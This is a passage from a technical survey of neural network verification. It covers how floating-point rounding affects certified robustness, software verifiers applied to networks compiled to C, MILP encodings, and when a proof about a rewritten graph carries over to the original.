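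The result changes when someone else chooses the weights. Murray modified the three networks without changing their Lipschitz constants, but increased the MNIST network's rounding errors about a millionfold. That network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still declared it robust on 9,549 of 10,000 images at the standard distance. The search now found a counterexample for 24 of these images. It found 204 for the clothing network (2.5% of the certified images) and 370 for the CIFAR-10 network (7.9%). These counts are lower bounds.

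Accuracy tests would not have revealed the change, and neither would the certifier, because it does not check the size of the rounding errors. A company has little reason to expect false verdicts if it trains its own network and certifies it at ordinary distances, but it does not have that reassurance if it uses a real-number verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

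### Adding a bound on the rounding error

A proof about real numbers also holds for the program if the proof's margin is larger than the program's largest possible error. It is difficult to bound that error for every input in the region without running the program on each one.

Looking for a Lipschitz constant of the floating-point program itself does not work, because rounding makes the output jump. For example, the single-precision program for $(2^{24} + x) - 2^{24}$ returns 0 at $x = 1$ and 2 at the next representable number, which is $2^{-23}$ larger. Its Lipschitz constant would have to be at least $2^{24}$, which is too large to prove anything useful.

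Murray instead keeps the constant of the real-number network and bounds the rounding error separately. Let $\hat m$ be the lead that the program's outputs give, $E_0$ a bound on the difference between $\hat m$ and $m$ at the original input $x$, and $E_\epsilon$ a bound on the same difference at every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$. For any such input $x'$,

$$\hat m(x') \;\ge\; m(x') - E_\epsilon \;\ge\; m(x) - L\epsilon - E_\epsilon \;\ge\; \hat m(x) - E_0 - L\epsilon - E_\epsilon.$$

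The first step goes from the program to the real-number network at $x'$, the second uses the Lipschitz constant, and the third returns to the program at $x$. The network is robust in floating-point arithmetic if the last expression is positive for every other class. With $L = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$ again, and 0.03 for each error bound, a lead of 2 still passes, now with a margin of 0.74. A lead of 1.25 passes the real-number check but fails this one.

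The bounds $E_0$ and $E_\epsilon$ come from following the error through the network layer by layer. In single precision, rounding changes the result of an operation by at most a fraction $u = 2^{-24}$ of its value, leaving aside numbers extremely close to zero. For a sum of $n$ products, the total error is then at most

$$\left((1 + u)^n - 1\right) \times \text{the sum of the absolute values of the products},$$

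whatever order the program adds them in. This is how the method deals with an unknown order. For the sum $1 + 1 + 2^{24} - 2^{24}$, treated as four products, the formula gives an error of at most about 8. Every possible result therefore lies between about −6 and 10, which is a wide range but does include 0, 1 and 2. A verifier that used it could no longer prove that the output is at least 1.5.

For a layer with weight matrix $W$, added vector $b$ and ReLU, let $r$ be a bound on the length of the exact input vector and $D$ a bound on the error it already contains. The error after the layer is at most

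$$D' = \left(\|W\| + \kappa \,\||W|\|\right) D + \kappa \,\||W|\|\, r + u\|b\|,$$

plus a minute term for results near zero. Here $\|W\|$ is the spectral norm, $|W|$ is the matrix with all minus signs removed, and $\kappa = (1 + u)^{n+1} - 1$. The layer stretches the error it receives and adds new error in proportion to the size of its input. ReLU adds none, because it is exact in floating point. For the whole region, the calculation starts with $D = 0$ and $r = \|x\| + \epsilon$. To obtain $E_0$, it starts from $r = \|x\|$ instead.

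These formulas are valid only if no number becomes too large for the format, which in single precision happens at about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. So before the certifier bounds a layer's error, it checks that neither a single product nor the accumulated sum can overflow for any input in the region. This check uses the previous layer's error bound, and the current layer's bound relies on the check. The argument is an induction over the layers, starting from the input layer, which has no error.

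The certifier must also avoid underestimating the spectral norms, which would make every later step unsound. A simple upper bound is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, but for the hidden layers of these networks it is 4 to 16 times too large. Murray tightens this bound by repeatedly multiplying a matrix by its own transpose, which squares the spectral norm each time. After 12 rounds, the Frobenius norm of the result is still an overestimate, but taking its 4,096th root reduces a 20-fold overestimate, for example, to less than 0.1%. The certifier does the multiplications in double precision and adds a proven bound on their rounding error. This takes 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with tens of hours for the earlier certifier's exact fractions.

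Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step by machine. The certification program is separate, written in Python, and has no such proof. Murray tested it on all the counterexamples from the earlier searches, and it rejected every false verdict. On the modified networks, it certified nothing at the standard distances.

### What the method assumes about the machine

The guarantee holds for a stated number format, here single precision, with each operation rounded separately to the nearest representable number. It holds for any order of addition within a dot product, although the Rocq proof covers only the usual first-to-last order. It doesn't depend on the certifier's precision, unlike the interval calculation that missed two of the three sums.

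Real software can break even these modest assumptions. Murray found that TensorFlow, a common framework, replaces extremely small results with zero in single and double precision and offers no supported way to turn this off. The theory can accommodate this with slightly larger constants, but that extension has been proved only on paper. The theory does not cover operations fused by a runtime, kernels written for particular hardware, reduced-precision accelerators, or activations that round, such as the sigmoid. It covers batch normalisation only if a tool has folded it into a neighbouring layer.

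### The cost in certified accuracy

The stricter check proves fewer images robust. The following table gives the certified accuracy of six networks in per cent. The third column uses only worst-case error bounds. For the last column, the certifier also ran each network in double precision and measured how far the two runs differed at the original image and how large the intermediate values were. It then combined these measurements with proven bounds to cover the rest of the region. This is possible before deployment, when there is time to run the network twice.

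| Network | Real arithmetic | Single precision, worst case | Single precision, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS particle data | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST characters, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

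The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its certified accuracy in the worst-case version. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers but loses less than one percentage point, so network size doesn't explain the loss. The error bound grows with the length of the input vector, while the real-number check depends on $\epsilon$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and its vector is on average about 207 times as long as the distance to certify, compared with 35 times for EMNIST, so rounding takes up a much larger share of the available lead. Network width also matters, but less. When Murray widened the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer, the worst-case share of test points that lost their certificate rose from 0.42% to 5.93%.

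In double precision, the stricter check certifies exactly the same inputs as the real-number check. In 16-bit arithmetic it certifies none, because $u$ is 8,192 times as large as in single precision and the error bounds become useless. This is a serious gap because newer accelerators often use formats with 16 bits or fewer.

### Comparison with ERAN

ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, also accounts for floating-point rounding. Its graphics-card version, GPUPoly, computes linear bounds for every neuron and widens them to allow for rounding. As shipped, its single-precision mode proved almost nothing on four of the five image networks. Murray therefore compared against a modified configuration that does the analysis in double precision and accounts for only part of the single-precision rounding. This favours ERAN, and the results in its single-precision column are not sound.

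| Network | ERAN, real arithmetic | ERAN, single precision | Lipschitz check, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 97.09 | 96.73 | 95.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 41.26 | 3.00 | 27.52 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46 | 52.13 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.69 | 70.06 |

(Certified accuracy in per cent. The last column is the version with measurements.)

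On CIFAR-10, ERAN's linear bounds are better than the Lipschitz check in real arithmetic, but allowing for rounding removes more than nine tenths of ERAN's certified accuracy. ERAN attaches a rounding term to each product, and these terms accumulate with the network's width and depth, whereas the Lipschitz check adds a single error term to the lead at the end. The Lipschitz check is also faster. It takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, excluding the one-off calculation of the norms, while ERAN takes 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics card.

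The comparison is also uneven in other ways. ERAN had an easier task, because it had to cover only a box that fits inside the ball covered by Murray's Lipschitz method. But all the networks were trained to have small Lipschitz constants, which favours Murray's method. For a network trained without that aim, the Lipschitz bound could be too loose to certify anything, however small the rounding error.

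### Verifying the program's code

Another approach is to verify the code that runs instead of the real-number network. Software verifiers check whether a program can ever violate a condition written into its code, and many model floating-point numbers at the level of individual bits. Manino and colleagues converted networks into C programs with existing tools, then used eight software verifiers to check the networks' properties.

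The activation function SoftSign, $x/(1 + |x|)$, never decreases as $x$ grows in real arithmetic, but it can when computed in single precision. For example, $x = 15$ gives 0.9375, while a slightly larger input, about 15.00000286, gives about 0.93749994. The addition rounds the denominator up by enough to make the computed quotient smaller. A real-number proof that SoftSign never decreases would be correct but would not apply to this code.

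The C program fixes the number format, as an ONNX file does, but it also fixes the order of every addition. A sound verdict about the program is therefore practically sound for that implementation, on a machine that follows the assumed floating-point rules. The verdict doesn't extend to another runtime that executes the same ONNX file with the additions in a different order. Verification must also take into account which mathematical library the program will use, because the C standard leaves the exact results of functions such as the exponential to each system's library.

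Manino and colleagues assembled 912 questions, about half of them with a true property, and gave each verifier 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per question. They established most of the correct answers in advance, either by building the network around a known answer or by running small functions on every possible input. For the networks taken from VNN-COMP, they had to trust the real-number verifiers when these found no counterexample.

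On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the questions correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no conclusion on the rest. The four tools with the most correct answers had the following results.

| Tool | Correct "holds" | Correct "violated" | Wrong "holds" | Wrong "violated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 |

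Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, which don't break soundness. Only PeSCo wrongly answered "holds", which it did ten times, always on networks built from logical formulas. Many false alarms involved mathematical functions whose code the tools didn't have. When Manino and colleagues added the source code of the MUSL mathematical library, almost all of CBMC's and Pinaka's false alarms on the affected questions disappeared, but ESBMC solved slightly fewer of those questions.

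Network size is the main obstacle. The average tool correctly answered 42% of the questions about single layers, but less than 10% in every category of whole networks. Of 296 questions about small controllers trained by reinforcement learning, CBMC answered 80 correctly and the other seven tools answered none correctly. No tool solved any of the 35 questions about networks that estimate probability densities. The largest network in the collection has 170,000 parameters, while the smallest of Murray's image classifiers has about 216,000.

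Progress has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC answered 231 questions correctly, up from 162 for the 2024 version in the table, but also gave ten wrong answers. The 2026 version gave no wrong answers but only 114 correct ones. Manino and colleagues expect faster progress if software verifiers adopt linear bounds and branch-and-bound from neural network verifiers.

### Rounding inside a mixed-integer program

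A mixed-integer encoding can also allow for rounding. For an exact affine node, the encoding contains the equation $z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. If rounding can change the result by at most $e$, the encoding can replace the equation with

$$\sum_i w_i x_i + b - e \;\le\; z \;\le\; \sum_i w_i x_i + b + e.$$

The constraints for ReLU stay the same, because ReLU introduces no rounding error. If the solver shows that no values satisfy the constraints and the negated property together, no floating-point execution within those error limits can violate the property. The method is no longer complete, since the wider range may include values of $z$ that no execution produces.

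The choice of $e$, which depends on the number format, determines what the proof assumes. An encoding with a separate rounding error for each addition describes one particular order of addition. A single error for the whole sum, like the bound in Murray's method, covers every order but is usually looser. The solver's own rounding is a separate problem. Jia and Rinard observe that mixed-integer solvers normally calculate in floating point, and that those that give exact or conservative results were slow and had not been applied to neural networks.

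Yang and colleagues built a verifier of this type, FMIPVerify (*Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*, 2024). According to Murray, they evaluated it on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images reduced from 28 × 28 pixels to 7 × 7, with networks about a tenth the size of those in the Lipschitz experiments.

Integer arithmetic avoids the difficulty because adding whole numbers is exact as long as the result fits into the format, so the order of addition makes no difference. Jia and Rinard therefore suggested using quantised networks. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, encodes the bit-precise behaviour of such networks for processors that support only integers. A proof of this kind applies directly to the quantised network that runs on the device. But quantisation changes the weights and the intermediate results,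 so the proof doesn't automatically apply to the original floating-point network.

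## When a proof about a rewritten graph holds for the original

A proof about a quantised network doesn't automatically apply to the network it came from, and the same problem arises whenever a verifier analyses a rewritten graph. Write $f$ for the original graph, $g$ for the rewritten one and $X$ for the input region. To conclude from a proof about $g$ that $f$ has a property, one needs three premises:

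1. The verifier is sound.
2. The verifier answered "holds" for the property of $g$ on $X$.
3. If $g$ has the property on $X$, so does $f$.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) state this argument as a formal proof rule in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. The argument is logically trivial, but they spell it out because a certificate from a verifier like Marabou covers only the network the verifier received. They propose a proof in two parts, one for the property of $g$ and one for the link between $g$ and $f$. The paper gives a design for a system that produces such proofs, but no implementation.

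Without a link between the rewritten graph and the original network $f$, even a perfect verifier proves nothing about $f$. A faulty rewrite can lead to a false conclusion, as the lost minus sign did earlier. For example, if a tool deletes the second ReLU of the absolute-value network $f$, it leaves $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$, which is 0 for every $x$ from 0 to 1. A verifier can correctly prove that $g$ is at most 0.5 on this interval, but the bound doesn't hold for $f$, since $f(1) = 1$.

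The same argument applies when someone verifies $f$ and then deploys an optimised version $g$, except that the link must run the other way, so that $g$ has the property whenever $f$ does. Developers often don't establish this link. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) notes that most techniques for compressing networks have no formal proof of correctness and rely on empirical evidence. If a verification tool and a runtime each rewrite the exported file, the argument needs two links, one from the verified graph to the exported graph and one from the exported graph to the graph that runs.

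### Relations that could provide the link

The link covers only one property. A tool's developers usually don't know which properties people will want to check on a rewritten graph, so they aim for a relation between $f$ and $g$ that covers many properties at once. The table compares six candidate relations, each of which must hold for every input in $X$.

| Relation | Meaning | "Holds" carries from $g$ to $f$ for | "Holds" carries from $f$ to $g$ for |
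|---|---|---|---|
| Bitwise equality | The two programs return the same bits | Every property of the programs | Every property of the programs |
| Equality over the reals | The outputs are equal in exact arithmetic, on $X$ and everywhere else | Every property of the real-number functions | Every property of the real-number functions |
| Equality on $X$ only | The outputs are equal on $X$ and may differ elsewhere | Every property whose input region lies inside $X$ | Every property whose input region lies inside $X$ |
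| Difference at most $\delta$ | Each output of $f$ is within $\delta$ of the same output of $g$ | Thresholds that $g$ meets with a margin of at least $\delta$, and class comparisons with at least $2\delta$ | The same, with the margins of $f$ |
| Same top class | The largest output belongs to the same class | Robustness and other properties of the predicted class | Robustness and other properties of the predicted class |
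| Containment | $g$ returns a set of outputs that includes the output of $f$ | Every property | No property in general |

"Violated" verdicts transfer in the opposite direction to "holds" verdicts. If every property that holds for $f$ also holds for $g$, then $f$ violates every property that $g$ violates. Containment does not guarantee this, so a counterexample for $g$ may not be one for $f$.

### Equality in which arithmetic, and where

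The rewritten network is usually required to give the same output as the original for every input. DNNV, a tool that converts networks into simpler standard forms so that more verifiers can read them, has this requirement in its documentation, on the page *DNN Simplification*. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) calls this relation strict equivalence. The relation is transitive, so a sequence of exact rewrites is also exact.

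Such a definition must also specify the arithmetic, because two graphs can compute the same function in one number format but not in another. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) treats number formats as different interpretations of the same network, so the same weights give one function on the real numbers, another in single precision and another in 4-bit or 8-bit integers.

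Two networks can be equal over the reals but not in floating point, or the reverse. Consider $f(x) = (2^{24} + x) - 2^{24}$, with $x$ between 0 and 1. A tool that cancels the two constants gets $g(x) = x$, which equals $f$ over the reals, but in single precision $g$ returns $x$ while $f$ always returns 0. If the tool instead replaces $f$ with the constant 0, the two programs return the same bits for every input in this range, but the real-number functions differ.

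The relation therefore has to match the kind of soundness the verifier offers. If a theoretically sound verifier returns "holds" for $g$, and $f$ and $g$ are equal over the reals, then the property also holds for $f$ as a real-number function. Extending the result to the program that runs $f$ still requires a bound on the rounding errors of $f$, and those of $g$ are irrelevant. If the verifier is practically sound, its result for the program that runs $g$ also holds for the program that runs $f$ when the two are bitwise equal. If the order of addition can change between runs, each program can return different outputs for the same input. The suitable relation is then containment, meaning that every output $f$ may return must be one that $g$ may return.

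The rewritten graph does not need to equal the original outside $X$. The faulty rewrite $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$ is correct on $[-1, 0]$, because $-x$ is never negative there and so the deleted ReLU had no effect. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) proposes using the stability of a network's neurons to shrink it before verification. A ReLU is stable only relative to an input region, so a network without its stable ReLUs is guaranteed to match the original only on the region for which the tool computed the bounds. If someone saves the smaller network and reuses it for a query with a larger region, the resulting proof may not hold for the original network.

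### The tolerance rule

Some rewrites change the outputs slightly, for instance by storing the weights with fewer digits. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, call two networks $\varepsilon$-equivalent on an input set if the distance between their output vectors is less than $\varepsilon$ for every input in the set. Write $\delta$ for such a limit, to keep it apart from the size $\epsilon$ of an input change, and suppose that it applies to each output separately:

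$$|f_i(x) - g_i(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every output } i \text{ and every } x \text{ in } X.$$

Suppose also that a verifier has proved that class $y$ leads every other class $j$ in $g$ by at least $m$, so $g_y(x) - g_j(x) \ge m$ on all of $X$. In the worst case, the rewrite has raised the output for $y$ by $\delta$ and lowered the output for $j$ by $\delta$. Undoing both changes gives

$$f_y(x) - f_j(x) \;\ge\; (g_y(x) - \delta) - (g_j(x) + \delta) \;\ge\; m - 2\delta.$$

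If this number is at least 0, $f$ is robust on $X$ too.

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $m = 0.05$, the original network keeps a margin of at least 0.03. With $m = 0.015$, the rule gives a lower bound of $-0.005$, which is too low to show that $f$ is robust. For example, $g$ might return 0.515 for the right class and 0.500 for another, while $f$ returns 0.505 and 0.510 and picks the wrong class. But $f$ may also be robust, and showing that would require verifying $f$ directly or proving a $\delta$ of at most 0.0075.

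An ordinary "holds" result for robustness shows only that $m$ is at least 0, which is not enough for a transfer with any positive $\delta$. The query should include the margin that the transfer needs. For $\delta = 0.01$, the verifier has to prove that the right class in $g$ leads by at least 0.02. A threshold property involves only one output, so it needs a margin of only $\delta$. With the same $\delta$, proving that an output of $g$ is at most 1.49 shows that the same output of $f$ is at most 1.5.

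The rule assumes that two outputs can both be wrong by the full $\delta$, in opposite directions. A smaller margin can be enough if more is known about the error. If the Euclidean distance between the two output vectors is at most 0.01, the lead can shrink by at most $\sqrt{2} \times 0.01$, or about 0.0141, so the margin of 0.015 is enough. Bounding the error separately in each direction can also help. *QEBVerif* (2022) describes how to compute an interval $[a, b]$ that contains the quantisation error for a whole input region. If $f_i(x) - g_i(x)$ lies in such an interval for every output, the lead shrinks by at most $b - a$. For the interval $[-0.002, 0.01]$ that is 0.012, which leaves 0.003 of the margin.

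All of this requires a $\delta$ proved for the whole of $X$. Running both networks on many inputs and taking the largest difference gives a lower bound on the true maximum. This can show that a claimed $\delta$ is too small, but the rule needs an upper bound. Like violations of a property, large differences may occur only in a small part of the region that random inputs are likely to miss.

Proving $\delta$ can take a lot of computation. Deciding $\varepsilon$-equivalence for two arbitrary ReLU networks is coNP-complete, as hard in the worst case as proving a property of a single network. If only one property matters, verifying $f$ directly may be better. Proving $\delta$ is worthwhile when the result can be reused for many properties on the same region, or when the rewrite is simple enough to prove $\delta$ algebraically.

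Tolerances also add up. If $f$ and $g$ differ by at most 0.01, and $g$ and $h$ do too, then $f$ and $h$ may differ by as much as 0.02, so agreement within a fixed tolerance isn't transitive. A long chain of rewrites can use up the whole margin even if each error would be harmless alone.

### The same top class

For classifiers, proving a small $\delta$ may be unnecessary. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues recommend $\varepsilon$-equivalence for networks that predict numbers and top-1 equivalence for classifiers. Top-1 equivalence requires only that the two networks always choose the same class. If $g$ gives the same class throughout $X$ and $f$ always chooses the same class as $g$, then $f$ is robust on $X$, regardless of the margins.

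A rewrite that preserves the top class can still change properties that depend on the size of the outputs. For example, removing a softmax from the end of a network never changes which class comes first, so a proof of robustness for either network holds for the other. But a proof that every output is at most 1 doesn't carry over when the softmax is removed. Softmax turns the scores 3 and 1 into about 0.88 and 0.12, and its outputs never exceed 1, while the score of 3 does.

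A small numerical difference doesn't guarantee the same class either, as in the earlier example with outputs 0.515 and 0.500. Teuber, Kern and colleagues therefore argue for analysing equivalence of classifications separately.

Their formal definition requires that whenever a class has the highest output in the first network, possibly tied with others, it also has the highest output in the second, which may have extra ties. Outputs of (2, 1) in the first network and (1, 1) in the second satisfy the definition, but swapping them does not. If robustness means that the right class is never behind, the verified network has to be the first one. Otherwise the proof could hold when the right class only ties for the highest output in $g$ and is behind in $f$.

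### Containment and spurious counterexamples

Exact equality, in the arithmetic that matters, is always sufficient for the transfer. It isn't necessary, and a whole family of verification methods deliberately replaces the network with one that computes something else. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, consider properties of the form "the output is at most $c$" and build a smaller network $g$ with

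$$f(x) \le g(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

If $g$ never exceeds $c$, neither does $f$. This is a form of containment in which $g(x)$ stands for the set of all numbers up to $g(x)$.

One method makes the network smaller by merging neurons. A careless merge could lower the output, so the method first converts the network into an equivalent one in which each hidden neuron's outgoing weights all have the same sign, and raising the neuron's value either always pushes the output up or always pushes it down. This conversion can quadruple the number of neurons. The method then merges neurons in the same layer that share both the sign of their outgoing weights and the direction of their effect on the output. When it merges two neurons that push the output up, the merged neuron gets the larger of their weights on each incoming connection and the sum of their weights on each outgoing one.

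One step of their example starts from the output

$$8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1 - x_2) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 3x_2),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ come from earlier ReLUs and are never negative. The larger incoming weights are 4 and −1, and the outgoing weights add up to 12, so the merged network computes $12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1 - x_2)$. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the output rises from 40 to 48.

Suppose the property requires an output of at most 45. The merged network violates it at this point, although the network before the merge doesn't. Such an input is called a spurious counterexample. Any counterexample is easy to check by running the original network on it. If the original also violates the property, the verdict is "violated". Otherwise the method splits one of the merged neurons, preferably one whose merge changed the calculation a lot at this input, and verifies the slightly larger network.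 In the worst case it undoes every merge and verifies a network equivalent to the original.

The inequality lets us transfer only upper bounds from $g$ to $f$. A proof that $g$ is always at least 1 gives no lower bound on $f$, which may be much smaller.

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz combined the method with Marabou and tested it on ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 20 hours per query. On 90 queries about two properties, the combination solved 58 and Marabou alone solved 35. On 900 robustness queries, the combination solved 805 and Marabou alone solved 893, but where both succeeded, the combination's median time was 0.026 seconds, compared with 15.07 for Marabou. So abstraction can save much time but sometimes wastes it on spurious counterexamples. In the first experiment, the networks on which the method finally succeeded were easier to verify than the originals even though they were larger,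 with 385 nodes on average compared with 310.

Other abstractions produce a network that outputs a set. The verifier CORA, for example, can replace a neuron's contribution with an interval. If a neuron always lies between 0.4 and 0.6 on $X$ and has an outgoing weight of 2, it contributes between 0.8 and 1.2 to the next neuron. CORA deletes the neuron and adds the interval $[0.8, 1.2]$ instead. The new network returns a set $g(x)$ that contains $f(x)$, so if every value in every one of these sets satisfies the output condition, $f$ does too. This works for any output condition, but only on the region for which CORA computed the neuron's range.

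*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) states containment for the region $X$ as a whole, requiring the set of outputs of $f$ on $X$ to lie inside the set of outputs of $g$ on $X$. This is weaker than containment at each input, but it is enough for a fixed output condition on all of $X$. Containment on $X$ may not hold on a smaller region. For example, $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 1 - x$ have the same set of outputs on $[0, 1]$, but on $[0.5, 1]$, $g$ never exceeds 0.5 and $f$ reaches 1. A proof about $g$ on part of the region therefore carries over to $f$ only if containment also holds on that part.

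### Equivalent graphs with different verdicts

If $f$ and $g$ are equal on $X$, either both have the property or neither does, but a verifier may still prove it for only one of them. For instance, plain intervals couldn't prove that the output of the absolute-value network is at most 1.5 on $[-1, 1]$. If a tool rewrites the network's two ReLUs as a single absolute-value node, the interval for that node is $[0, 1]$, which proves the bound. Both "unknown" for the original network and "holds" for the rewritten one are sound answers.

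Relusplitter uses this effect to make verification harder. Li and Nguyen (2025) present the tool in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*. Many existing benchmarks had become too easy, and they wanted new test problems with a known relation to old ones. The tool replaces each stable ReLU it selects with three ReLUs, two of them unstable.

Their example has a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with $z = x_1 + x_2 + 1$, for $x_1$ between 1 and 4 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. Since $z$ lies between 3 and 7, the neuron is always active. Relusplitter picks a number inside this range, here 4.5, and computes

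$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 4.5), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(4.5 - z), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + 4.5).$$

If $z$ is at least 4.5, then $b = 0$ and $a - b = z - 4.5$. If $z$ is below 4.5, then $a = 0$ and $a - b$ is again $z - 4.5$. The last ReLU therefore always receives $z$, and the output is unchanged. But the inputs of $a$ and $b$ can each be positive or negative, so the example network now has four unstable ReLUs instead of two, and the number of on-off patterns to consider rises from 4 to 16.

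How much precision the rewrite loses depends on the bounding method. Plain intervals lose none here, because $a$ is at most 2.5 and $b$ at most 1.5, which gives the original range of 3 to 7. Linear bounds were exact for the stable neuron but are looser for its replacement. The upper line for $a$ is $0.625(z - 4.5) + 0.9375$. Combined with a lower line of slope 0.375 for $b$, it gives an upper bound of $z + 0.9375$ instead of $z$. The verifier has to branch to close this gap.

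Li and Nguyen prove that, in real arithmetic, the replacement is exact for fully connected and convolutional layers. In floating point, subtracting 4.5 and adding it back can lose digits. The full version of the tool also multiplies and divides by scaling factors, which Li and Nguyen keep within a range that avoids excessive rounding error. The original and rewritten networks may therefore not match bit for bit, and if a property is true by an extremely small margin, one of the two programs might violate it.

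For the experiments, they chose 350 instances that verifiers could solve quickly, from four competition benchmarks. They also built a control version of each network with the same added neurons but no extra instability, to separate the effect of instability from the effect of size. The table shows the extra time as a multiple of the original time, so 1 means twice as long and a negative number means faster.

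| Benchmark | Verifier | Control, mean | Relusplitter, mean | Relusplitter, median | Relusplitter, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 0.25 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 55.59 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 5.72 |
| ACAS Xu | nnenum | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 3.91 |
| MNIST, fully connected | α,β-CROWN | 0.07 | 11.61 | 0.10 | 148.78 |
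| MNIST, fully connected | Marabou | −0.23 | 5.59 | 0.72 | 19.04 |
| MNIST, fully connected | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 5.39 | 0.29 | 65.16 |
| MNIST, fully connected | nnenum | 0.58 | 6.49 | 3.73 | 53.66 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (Oval21) | α,β-CROWN | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.87 | 25.16 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (Oval21) | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 8.83 | 1.63 | 44.52 |
| CIFAR-10, residual (SRI ResNet) | α,β-CROWN | 3.05 | 6.23 | 0.06 | 185.23 |
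| CIFAR-10, residual (SRI ResNet) | NeuralSAT | 0.07 | 3.94 | 0.88 | 78.40 |

The medians are mostly small, so the typical instance became only a little slower. A minority of instances account for the large averages. Many instances were so easy that starting the program took most of the time. The time limit cuts off the slowest runs, so the real slowdowns may be larger. The control networks caused little delay in most rows, which suggests that instability matters more than size. The exception is α,β-CROWN on the residual networks, where verification took about four times as long on average with the control version alone.

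After rewriting, some instances that had been solved came back "unknown". All four verifiers had solved the 41 original MNIST instances. On the rewritten versions, with three times as long to run, Marabou timed out on 13, α,β-CROWN on three, nnenum on one and NeuralSAT on none. Li and Nguyen also reran 55 rewritten CIFAR-10 instances that had timed out, allowing 20 minutes for each, and only seven were solved.

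No verifier returned "holds" for one version of a network and "violated" for another. Such a contradiction would have revealed an error in the verifier or the rewrite, or a rounding problem, even if nobody knew the correct result. However, nnenum crashed on some rewritten networks after handling the originals. VNN-COMP adopted Relusplitter as a benchmark in 2025, and Kaulen and colleagues report that the rewritten instances there also had three times the time limit of the originals.

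A failed proof on one graph is therefore weak evidence against the property. If several graphs are equal on $X$, one can run the verifier on each, and a sound "holds" result for any of them proves the property for all.

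## Graph rewrites and the conditions under which they are correct

Most tools that rewrite networks do so to make verification easier or possible, but Relusplitter rewrites them to make it harder. Many verifiers support only some of ONNX's operators. According to DNNV's documentation, many can't handle batch normalisation or explicit padding (which adds a border of constant values to a tensor), and some can't handle transposition. Tools therefore replace these operators with more common ones.

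A smaller graph usually takes less time to analyse, and it can also give tighter bounds. Suppose two nodes $p$ and $q$ both copy an input $x$ from $[-1, 1]$, and a third computes $r = p - 0.5q$. Interval analysis gives $[-1, 1]$ for $p$ and $[-0.5, 0.5]$ for $0.5q$, and therefore $[-1.5, 1.5]$ for $r$. If a tool merges the three nodes into $r = 0.5x$, the interval shrinks to $[-0.5, 0.5]$, which is the true range. Linear bounds are exact for affine nodes, so they would give this range without the merge. The benefit therefore depends on the verifier.

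Some rewrites make a network readable at the cost of looser bounds. DNNV can replace max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window of pixels, by using the identity

$$\max(a, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-b).$$

The last two terms together equal $b$. For $a$ and $b$ in $[0, 1]$, the maximum lies in $[0, 1]$, but adding the intervals of the three terms gives $[0, 2]$. The identity gives the maximum of only two numbers at a time, so a window of four pixels needs four convolutions, each followed by a ReLU. DNNV applies this rewrite only if the user asks for it.

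Tools that optimise networks for fast execution can remove structure that a verifier needs. *SlimONNX* (Ma, 2026) gives the example of an optimiser that combines a convolution, a batch normalisation and a ReLU into one piece of GPU code, which runs fast but leaves a verifier no separate layers to bound. SlimONNX is Ma's own tool for simplifying ONNX files before verification.

Each rewrite below is exact over the real numbers when its conditions hold, but most change the rounding.

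### Constants and identities

Constant folding replaces a node whose inputs are all constants with its result. The node must return the same result every time, so a tool can't fold an operator that draws random numbers. It also can't safely fold a stored weight that the caller may override.

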